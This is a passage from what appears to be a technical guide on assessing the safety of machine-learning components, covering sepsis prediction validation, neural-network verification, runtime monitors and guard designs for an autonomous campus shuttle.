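In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis patients, or 67%. But it raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only about 12% of those alerts were correct. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

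The large dataset did not prevent this, because the problem was how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. If a patient had sepsis for six hours before anyone ordered a test, an alert one hour before the order would count as early. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

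A careful reader with access to the definitions could have noticed both problems without any patient data. The claim that mattered to hospitals was that the model warns doctors of something they do not yet know. To assess it, a reader would ask what the doctors already knew when the model produced each score. Some of the model's inputs, including antibiotic orders, were signs that a doctor already suspected an infection. Epic kept the model proprietary, which made such questions harder to answer, but an assessor could have refused to accept the claim until Epic answered them.

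The 2021 comparison changed the hospital, the definition of sepsis and the choice of scores all at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that isolated the timing of the scores by keeping the hospital and the model the same. Among 77,000 patients, the model performed well mainly in the part of the stay when doctors needed it least. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

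### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found at three sites. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers excluded scores generated after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The new version therefore corrected much of the original problem.

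The old version had an AUC of 0.65 at one of these health systems and 0.84 at another. A developer who tested it at only one site could have found it much better or worse than it was elsewhere, so the assessor should have a say in choosing the site. The new version also varied, needing an alert threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another to catch 60% of sepsis cases. A hospital that needed 14 but copied the threshold of 37 would miss many more patients than it expected.

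The study also contains a real example of u. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. At Michigan these were 30.1% of all sepsis cases. The model missed 40% of the remaining cases at the chosen threshold. If the excluded patients count as missed, u is 0.301, q is 1, and the total miss rate is 0.699 × 0.4 + 0.301, or about 58%. Whether they should count depends on the claim, since no warning system can do much for a patient who arrives with obvious sepsis. But a hospital that reads only the 60% detection rate would not know that these patients were left out.

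The researchers' definition of sepsis required that somebody had eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised could not count as a case. This resembles the mistake of taking the shuttle's list of encounters from the detector's own log.

The average also hides a weak subgroup. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at nine hospitals in Massachusetts and New Hampshire without showing its scores to clinicians. The overall AUC was 0.89, but it was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who had most of the sepsis cases. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and the model could easily rank them below the seriously ill, which raised the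 overall AUC. The overall AUC also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

### When synthetic data can count

Some conditions are too rare or too dangerous for testing the shuttle's detector with real people, such as a child stepping out from behind a van. Developers can instead generate these encounters in a simulator or alter real images. Picardi and colleagues allow for such synthetic data alongside data from real systems.

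Although synthetic encounters cannot count towards p, they can help to set a limit on q for conditions that the developer knows about but has rarely recorded. If those conditions make up 1% of use, q has to be below only about 0.5%, and 592 encounters without a miss would support that rate at 95% confidence. The simulator then has to be realistic enough to distinguish a miss rate of 1 in 200 from a worse one, which is a much easier task than demonstrating 1 in 10,000. (When the assessor combines this with the 95% confidence in p, the guaranteed confidence in the total is only 90%.)

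To check whether a simulator reproduces the causes of real failures, an assessor can have real encounters recreated in it and compare the detector's results one by one. This is a better check than whether the images look realistic, because a detector may depend on details that people do not notice. Suppose the detector misses 10 of 200 real encounters and 10 of the 200 recreated ones. The rates match, but if only one encounter is missed in both, the simulated misses probably have different causes from the real ones. The comparison should include difficult conditions close to those the developer wants to simulate, since matching results on a sunny day are little evidence that the results would match in rain.

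The test encounters should also come from a different source than any synthetic training data, because a detector trained on one simulator's pedestrians may learn to recognise the way that simulator draws people. If a neural network generated the images, the assessor has a second learned component to judge. The frequencies of the encounters must come from real traffic, because a simulator can produce any number of children behind vans but cannot show how many the shuttle will meet.

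## What formal proofs and explanations of the model add

More testing can shrink the untested share of use but never remove it. A formal verifier tries to prove that a property of the output holds for every input in a specified region, including untested ones. Unlike a generalisation bound, the proof needs no assumption about where future inputs come from. But it does need a precise definition of the region and the property, and nobody knows how to define the ones that matter most for a camera-based detector.

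### A proof for a very small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units of the usual type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

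1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.
2. By the same reasoning, h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. Therefore y lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. For y to reach 2, both hidden units would have to equal 1, but one of them is always 0. The verifier can split the region at x₁ = 0.5 and bound y on each half. If x₁ is at most 0.5, then h₁ is at most 0.5. If x₁ is at least 0.5, then h₂ is at most 0.5. In both cases y is at most 1.5, and the two halves cover every input, so the proof is complete.

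Better tools track how each unit depends on the inputs. Here h₁ is at most (1 + x₁ − x₂)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x₁ + x₂)/2. Adding these gives y ≤ 1 without splitting.

A verifier can also find an input that violates the property, called a counterexample, or run out of time. Checking every on/off combination of the ReLUs would eventually show whether the property holds for any such network, but 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Practical tools therefore split into cases only where their bounds are too loose.

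### ACAS Xu

The best-known success of this method is ACAS Xu, which tells a drone how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Engineers computed the advice in advance for a grid of situations and stored it in lookup tables of more than 2 GB. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the tables in under 3 MB. The MLEAP Consortium describes the aim as a model that fits the tables completely.

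Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The advice is the option with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).

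In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a verifier called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks, including:

- If the intruder is more than about 17 km away and much slower than the drone, "clear of conflict" does not get the worst score.
- If the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".
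- If the intruder is close and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.

Using Reluplex, Katz and colleagues found violations of the first of these properties in nearly all the networks they checked for it. A distant, slow intruder could therefore make the drone turn unnecessarily, which is a nuisance but probably not a danger.

Some of the original checks took days and some never finished, but tools are now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 checks on these networks, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools settled all of them, producing proofs for 139 and finding violations in 47.

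Some of the 47 violations are probably not dangerous faults. The competition runs the head-on check on all 45 networks, including three that Katz and colleagues left out. Those three handle aircraft that are far apart vertically, for which "clear of conflict" can be the right advice.

The 139 proofs also leave most situations unchecked, because they cover only ten properties like the head-on one, in which both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more and so would meet within about a second. Each proof concerns a single piece of advice, so the proofs do not show that a whole sequence of turns keeps the aircraft apart. Verifiers can prove properties of a controller together with the system it controls, but mostly for simpler cases. The 2026 competition included 12 such networks with two to six inputs, and the best tools proved six safe and the other six unsafe.

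A hybrid design that Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed in 2021 covers the whole input space. They divide it into boxes between neighbouring points of the lookup table. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network gives only advice that the table also gives there. The drone uses the network in boxes with a proof and the relevant part of the original table in the others. The design uses more memory than the networks alone, but every situation has either a proof or the table's answer. The assessor still has to decide whether the tables are right, as with any conventional specification.

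### Why the same method fails for the shuttle's detector

ACAS Xu has two advantages over the shuttle's detector: an engineer can define a region of its inputs in feet and degrees, and the lookup table supplies a correct answer to compare with. The detector has no specification, so nobody can define the region "all images that show a person in the shuttle's path" in pixel values. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) calls the wider problem an open context, an environment that engineers cannot specify fully enough to define the desired behaviour in all conditions.

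Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, which doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. A network is locally robust for a particular image if its classification stays the same whenever each pixel value changes by at most a small amount, ε. With ε = 2/255, each value may change by up to two levels on a 256-level brightness scale.

One network in the 2026 competition, which its developer trained for robustness, labels 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verifier also proved that no change of up to 2/255 produces a wrong answer. Training a network of the same design for changes of up to 8/255 reduced accuracy to 57.2%, with proofs for 35.5%.

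A network can also be robust and wrong. A detector that never reports anyone is robust, because no change to an image alters its answer. The 66.0% figure includes only correctly labelled images, which removes this problem for the test images but not for new ones. An image of a person in an unfamiliar coat differs from every recorded image by far more than 2/255, so no proof about the recorded images covers it.

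Some researchers define the region by camera movement, which at least has a physical meaning. The MetaRoom networks in the 2026 competition identify indoor objects, and the winning tool proved 93 of 100 properties about small camera movements. Typical limits were 0.00025 degrees or a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the shuttle travels in about two millionths of a second at 20 km/h.

Another approach places an image generator in front of the network being verified. In one set of competition networks, the generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead, and the property to be proved is that the network estimates the distance correctly from the picture. This reduces the inputs from thousands of pixel values to five numbers. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so the assessor has to find out whether those include the pictures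 the network will receive in real use.

### How large a network can tools verify?

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, with 24 regular and six extended sets. A tool called α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, including these:

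| Network | Inputs | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts, from sensor readings | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Object detector, simplified from YOLOv2 | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with mostly one-bit weights | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
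| Image classifier VGG-16 | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million weights, while the transformers have fewer than 80,000, but some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. Difficulty also depends on how many ReLUs could be either on or off within the region of allowed inputs. One set of problems uses networks rewritten into equivalent ones with more of these undecided ReLUs, which makes them harder to verify.

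The proportions in the table cannot be used to estimate how many ordinary images a tool could verify, because the organisers of several sets removed easy cases. The traffic sign result should still worry an assessor, because no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, even though two of the three networks label over 95% of German test signs correctly.

The simplified object detector is the closest to the shuttle's. Its property requires at least one predicted box to still identify the same object after small changes to the image. But its images measure 52 by 52 pixels, and a high-definition camera frame has more than 700 times as many pixel values. A much smaller network also replaces most of the original one.

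### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a computer program and may contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one, and a new tool called Agate had 955, partly because of a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

A false counterexample does little harm because anyone can run the network on that input and see that the property holds. No such quick check exists for a proof, so a false one is more dangerous. The competition counts a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner claimed 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the problem set's creators had removed images with easily found counterexamples and warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers.

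An assessor should therefore ask for the same result from a second tool that shares little code with the first. A proof that a separate, simpler program can check would be better still, and the competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. The developer's reputation is less useful. Vibecheck, which researchers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second in the 2026 competition with no recorded errors.

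Like a generalisation bound, a proof has to cover the version of the network that runs on the shuttle. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a property that holds only narrowly in the proof may fail on real hardware.

### Adding up small regions to get a failure rate

A collection of small regions could support a claim about the failure rate if somebody knew how often real inputs fall into each one. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build a reliability model on this idea. They divide the input space into m small cells and calculate

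λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

where

- Opᵢ is the probability that an input in real use falls into cell i, according to the operational profile;
- λᵢ is the probability that the network mislabels a random input from cell i;
- λ is the overall probability of a wrong label.

In their simplest example, a network classifies points in a square. The two closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they divide the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. They estimate each Opᵢ by smoothing the density of the recorded points, and each λᵢ by running the network on random points in the cell.

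The estimated failure probability is 0.489%, with a 97.5% upper confidence bound of 0.490%. (The table of results gives a variance of 0.000004, but the bound is correct only if that figure is the standard deviation.) With equal weights for all cells, the estimate would be 0.298%. The operational profile raises the estimate because inputs are common near the boundary between the two classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

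However, the network got 1.8% of the test points wrong, nearly four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues see the low failure rate across the cells as a sign that the network is robust. An assessor should first examine their assumptions:

- Each cell has only one correct label, and the data show how small the cells must be for this to hold.
- The recorded data represent real use.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
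- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
- Errors in the estimates for different cells are independent.

The third assumption lets them label cells that contain no data by taking the network's own majority answer as correct. A cell in which the network is always wrong therefore counts as free of errors, which can make the estimated failure rate too low. The independence assumption makes the margin of error too narrow, because neighbouring cells rely on the same density estimate and their errors do not cancel out. If the data represent real use, the test error is a direct estimate of the same failure rate, and an assessor should prefer it until somebody explains why the two estimates differ.

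Images have far too many possible cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from these, and sample cells around recorded images. They assume that this sampling is the main source of uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, training on deliberately altered images reduced the cell-based estimate of failure probability but raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3%, so the two measures rank the networks differently. The cell-based estimate is the better guide only if real variation resembles random noise around recorded images. That is plausible for sensor noise but not for pedestrians in new clothes.

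Formal proofs could replace the random sampling within cells. Dong and colleagues suggest a cautious rule for cases where the proven region is smaller than the cell, which in effect counts the rest of the cell as failures. When inputs have thousands of pixel values, this rule counts almost the whole cell as failures. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a proven region only 1% narrower than the cell in every direction fills less than a trillionth of the cell's volume.

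### Explanations as evidence

When nobody can write down the right property, an assessor may instead ask why the network gives its answers. A saliency map marks the pixels that seem to have influenced an output most. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used such maps to find that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag on many of the horse photographs. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier reported a horse.

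The map might similarly lead the shuttle's developer to suspect that the detector responds more to zebra crossings than to the people on them. Testing the detector on people away from crossings would show whether this was true. One confirmed dependence of this kind could refute the argument that good test results will carry over to real use.

A map that highlights the pedestrian is much weaker evidence in the detector's favour. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, which should change any map that reflects what a network has learned. Some methods passed this test, but the maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted signals. The explanation methods they tried were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the signal was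 subtle, such as a blurred background. Some methods also pointed to a planted signal in networks that did not use it.

A concept probe is a small classifier that a developer trains to predict something, such as whether a person is partly hidden, from the detector's internal values. Success shows that the information is present but not that the detector uses it. The probe may also have learned much of the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that probes on language models could also learn labels assigned to words at random. To find out whether the detector uses a concept, the developer has to change the relevant internal values and see whether the output changes.

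Newer methods have similar problems. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal values into features that people can try to name. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied them to language models with random weights and found that the features scored about as well on automated interpretability measures as features from trained models. That year, Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps of a language model and reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

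The shuttle's assessor could ask the developer to test an explanation method on known faults. Suppose the developer plants a shortcut in 20 copies of the detector, and the method finds it in 12, with no false alarms in 20 clean copies. If the assessor had estimated a 10% chance that the real detector had such a shortcut, that estimate would fall to about 4% if the method found none. The reduction would apply only to shortcuts like the planted ones, and the assessor would still need test encounters to estimate the detector's miss rate.

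## Using guards so that less depends on the learned component

Tests, proofs and explanations are meant to show that the detector deserves trust, but Bloomfield and Rushby would rather depend on it less. They argue that strong assurance requires near-complete understanding of every critical component, and that nobody has such an understanding of a trained network. The safety claim should therefore rest on a guard that engineers can specify and check by conventional methods, so that the system stays safe even when the network is wrong. They call this the dependability perspective, in contrast to the trustworthiness perspective, which seeks enough evidence about the learned component to rely on it directly. Many designs fall between the two, and the assessor has to decide how much reliance on each part is justified.

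A proof about the shuttle would have to cover every situation in advance, whereas a guard only has to check the current one and respond safely if the check fails. But the check may be wrong and the response may do harm, so the guard needs a hazard analysis too. A system may need several guards. The argument templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide for separate guards on the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the shuttle, these might check the rain sensor, the camera and the speed.

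### Guards with and without learned perception

A geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted block of airspace, needs no machine learning. A conventional navigation system works out the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over at the boundary. An assessor can check both without knowing how a learned autopilot chooses its route. (The ACAS Xu design that falls back on the original lookup table follows the same principle.)

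Such a guard can support a very strong claim, because a thorough check may leave the assessor nearly sure that it contains no fault. Suppose the autopilot tries to leave the permitted airspace on 1 flight in 100, and the assessor is 99% sure that the geofence is fault-free. Apart from hardware failures, a fault-free geofence stops every attempt, so the probability that the aircraft leaves the airspace on any given flight is at most 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying is valid because whether the geofence contains a fault does not depend on the flight.

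Pedestrians are a harder problem. The shuttle's perception software builds a model of the surroundings, and its driving software plans a path through that model. A conventional program can check whether the path crosses a person in the model. But if the detector missed the person, the model does not contain them and the check finds nothing wrong. The guard therefore needs its own way to detect people, and recognising people is the task the developer needed machine learning for. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" only if its guard works without learned components.

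Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a shuttle bus that runs on a dedicated track or rails, and so needs no sophisticated perception. If the campus shuttle has to share the road, a possible compromise is a radar system that brakes for any solid object ahead, without having to recognise it as a person.

### How much testing a radar guard saves

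Suppose that the radar guard misses 1 encounter in 100. The shuttle now fails to respond to a person only if the detector and the guard both miss them, so the claim of 1 in 10,000 can apply to the pair:

combined miss rate = p × c

where p is the detector's miss rate and c is the share of the detector's misses in which the guard fails too. The larger c is, the more testing the detector needs for 95% confidence in p:

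| Guard also fails in (c) | Permitted detector miss rate (p) | Encounters without a miss | Driving time for one shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the detector's misses (independent failures) | 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 7 months |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 6 years |

To measure c, the developer has to collect encounters that the detector missed and count how many the guard caught, because the guard's overall miss rate does not determine c. If the guard catches all 29 of 29 such encounters, the result supports the claim that c is at most 10% with 95% confidence, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. A test plan that allows the guard one failure needs 46 detector misses to support the same claim.

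Those 29 misses are hard to obtain. The failure-free test produces none, and a detector that misses 1 in 1,000 would need about 29,000 encounters, or nearly six years, to produce them. In almost the same time, the developer could test the detector and the guard together and support the combined claim directly. The guard therefore shortens testing only if the developer can find misses faster, for instance by staging difficult encounters with dummies. The staged misses have to resemble those in real use. Dark clothing can hide a dummy from a camera but not from a radar, so a test that relied mainly on dark clothing would make c look too small.

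As in the earlier example with simulated encounters, two results at 95% confidence together guarantee only 90% confidence, because the two 5% chances of a lucky pass can add up. The developer could reach 95% by running each test at 97.5%, which takes 3,688 encounters without a detector miss and 36 detector misses that the guard catches.

### Why two sensors may miss the same person

It would be tempting to assume independence and stop after three weeks. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that assumption and no strong reason to believe it, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. Suppose that 1 encounter in 100 is difficult, perhaps because a van hides most of the person. In 100,000 encounters, the results might be:

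| Encounters | Number | Detector misses | Guard misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 99,000 | 50 | 800 | 0.4 |
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.4 |

Within each of the first two rows, the detector and the guard fail independently. Over all encounters, the detector misses 1 in 1,000 and the guard 1 in 100, so multiplying the averages predicts one joint miss. The table has about ten, because both do worse in the same encounters. Separating the difficult encounters from the rest would correct the calculation if the developer could list them all. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the developer could, because new kinds of difficult scene do not seem to become rarer as engineers study more scenes.

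They give the example of the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, in which a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian under a driverless one. Probably no training set contained such a scene, so a second network trained on different data would have been just as unprepared. The Cruise software then mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian several yards. Pulling over is usually a safe response to a collision, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

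### The Uber crash, second by second

Different sensors can also lose their independence in the software that combines them. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. It was 9:58 p.m., and the road was dry and lit, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's page on its investigation. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the investigators' timeline:

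| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle |

The sensors had detected her for more than five seconds. But the software switched priority from one sensor to another, and as its classification of her kept changing, it never determined where she was going. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

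The remaining protection also failed. KPBS (2019) reported that Uber's braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking did not operate while the computer was driving. That left the human operator, who was looking down towards her phone, according to investigators quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News.

Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that developers now have better ways to combine sensors, but say nobody knows how to assure these methods. For the shuttle, the assessor should trace the radar signal all the way to the brakes. If it passes through the same tracking software as the camera's detections, one mistake in that software can disable both.

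### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of guard leaves perception to the network but tries to recognise images on which the network is likely to fail. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types:

- An operating-domain monitor compares conditions such as position with the permitted limits, using fixed rules.
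- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the image with the training data. Theirs measures brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges, and rejects images with extreme values.
- A model-scope monitor looks for signs of error inside the network. Theirs records the range of internal values that accompany correct detections and rejects detections outside it.

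OOD monitors have a basic difficulty because the developer has examples only of familiar inputs. Suppose no recording shows a person on a scooter holding an umbrella. Such people may be a rare part of normal campus traffic or something new. The recordings could be identical in both cases, so a monitor trained on them would produce the same output in both and be wrong in one.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove several impossibility theorems about this problem. They call detection learnable if some training method's error approaches the lowest achievable as examples accumulate, for every mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a given collection. No method can do this if the collection includes every possible mixture, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Even without overlap, detection with standard fully connected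 networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this hardly helps a developer with a realistic number of recordings. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ in content and style from the familiar ones, but they conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

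*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a more optimistic result. If every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from all familiar ones, a monitor that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will reject few familiar ones. But the paper also strengthens one of the impossibility results by showing that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough, even if the number of examples has no fixed limit. The shuttle's developer would have trouble justifying the required distance, because pictures of the same street at noon and at dusk may differ more, pixel by pixel, than two pictures of it at dusk, one with a person in a dark coat and one without.

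Fang and colleagues study inputs from new classes of object, but conditions can also change while the class stays the same, as when a pedestrian is in fog. Some researchers think that networks should learn to cope with changed conditions and that monitors should look only for new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues in response that changed conditions can hide the features on which a decision depends. If fog makes a person invisible to the camera, training cannot help the detector, and the shuttle has to slow down.

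### What monitors achieve in tests

Whether an image is unfamiliar is a poor guide to whether the detector will miss someone in it. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran an object detector on a standard set of everyday photographs, where it found 64.3% of the people. They then used monitors to reject suspicious photographs and measured the detection rate on the rest, with each monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate. Three standard OOD monitors raised the rate to only 65.1–65.5%, presumably because most of the misses occurred in ordinary pictures. A monitor that the researchers trained on examples of the detector's failures raised it to 84.5%.

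The advantage shrank when conditions changed. In pictures with rain, snow or fog, the trained monitor raised the detection rate from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six kinds of unfamiliar picture, including cartoons and sketches, the average rate rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new visual domains as well, but its results contradict this. The monitor also does not find the people the detector missed, so the shuttle would have to slow or stop for each rejected image.

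Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on a network that finds runways in simulated images of aircraft landings. By a strict standard of accuracy, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 images. Together, the monitors caught errors in 9.7% of all images and missed errors in 10.5%, but they also rejected another 31.1% on which the network was right. Rejecting the same number of images at random, 40.8% of the total, would have caught errors in about 8.2% of all images. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from rejecting so many images, and the network was still wrong on 17.7% of those that remained. The model-scope monitor was more selective. By itself, it caught errors in 4.0% of all images, about twice as many as rejecting the same number at random would have caught.

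The OOD monitor performed much better on some deliberately degraded images. In the densest simulated fog, it reduced undetected errors from 29.3% of images to 1.2%, though it rejected almost every image. With a medium frosted blur, it reduced undetected errors only from 38.6% to 32.7%. Dario and colleagues consider the current false-alarm rates too high for safety-critical use.

Other recent work suggests that a monitor's benchmark score is a weak basis for a claim about the shuttle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that monitors built on a classifier share its weaknesses, because the classifier was trained only to tell known classes apart. The classifier may label an unfamiliar object with high confidence. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best monitor changes with the type of image and the underlying network, and that one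 supposedly unfamiliar test picture duplicated a familiar one. In *CURE-OOD* (2026), which concerns predicting patients' survival from medical scans, several popular methods gave no reliable warning when the scan settings changed. More encouragingly, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports improvements under changed conditions for a method that its developers had tuned only on new classes.

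The assessor should therefore ask for a test of the chosen monitor with the shuttle's own detector, in the conditions that matter on the campus. The test should count the people the detector misses but the monitor catches, as well as the unfamiliar images the monitor recognises. A monitor that is too unreliable to control the brakes can still help select unusual recordings for engineers to examine later. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also describes this use.

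### False alarms and hazards that braking does not cure

A false-alarm rate that looks low in a paper can be intolerable in a vehicle. If the shuttle's camera takes ten images a second, a 5% rate produces a false alarm every two seconds on average. The developer could require five alarms in a row before the shuttle brakes, but this would take about half a second, during which the shuttle travels 2.8 metres.

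Abrupt stops can also injure passengers. On the figures assumed earlier, missed pedestrians lead to one injury every 20 years at the claimed miss rate. If 1 emergency stop in 1,000 injures a standing passenger, 50 false stops a year, or about one a week, would cause as many injuries as a perfect guard could prevent, though probably less serious ones. An assessor who sees only the guard's miss rate cannot tell whether the guard makes the shuttle safer overall.

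Some hazards remain no matter how well the guard brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. A stopped vehicle can also be a hazard. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

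### Crude guards and layered protection

These drawbacks are the main argument against guarding. A guard simple enough to assure may brake so often or so harshly that nobody wants to use the vehicle. A guard with better perception would act earlier and more gently, but it would need a learned component of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby say they are torn between the two. Defenders of simple guards reply that many circumstances can lead to a crash, but only a few responses are useful in the last second, mainly braking and swerving. A guard can choose between them without information about how the danger arose, but somebody still has to show that it will choose correctly.

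Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding a layer between the main system and the crude guard, as nuclear power stations do. A station's control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if the plant moves towards the edge of its safe range, and a separate shutdown system provides the assurance. In a self-driving car, the main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The crude guard would brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer with its own learned perception could treat the box as an unknown obstacle and change lanes early, so that the guard would not have to brake.

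The middle layer needs much weaker evidence than the guard, because it only has to make emergency stops rare enough to tolerate. Suppose the shuttle's radar guard would make 200 emergency stops a year without the middle layer, and the operator can accept 50. The middle layer then has to prevent at least three-quarters of them. Preventing 11 out of 11 in a representative test would show with 95% confidence that it meets this requirement.

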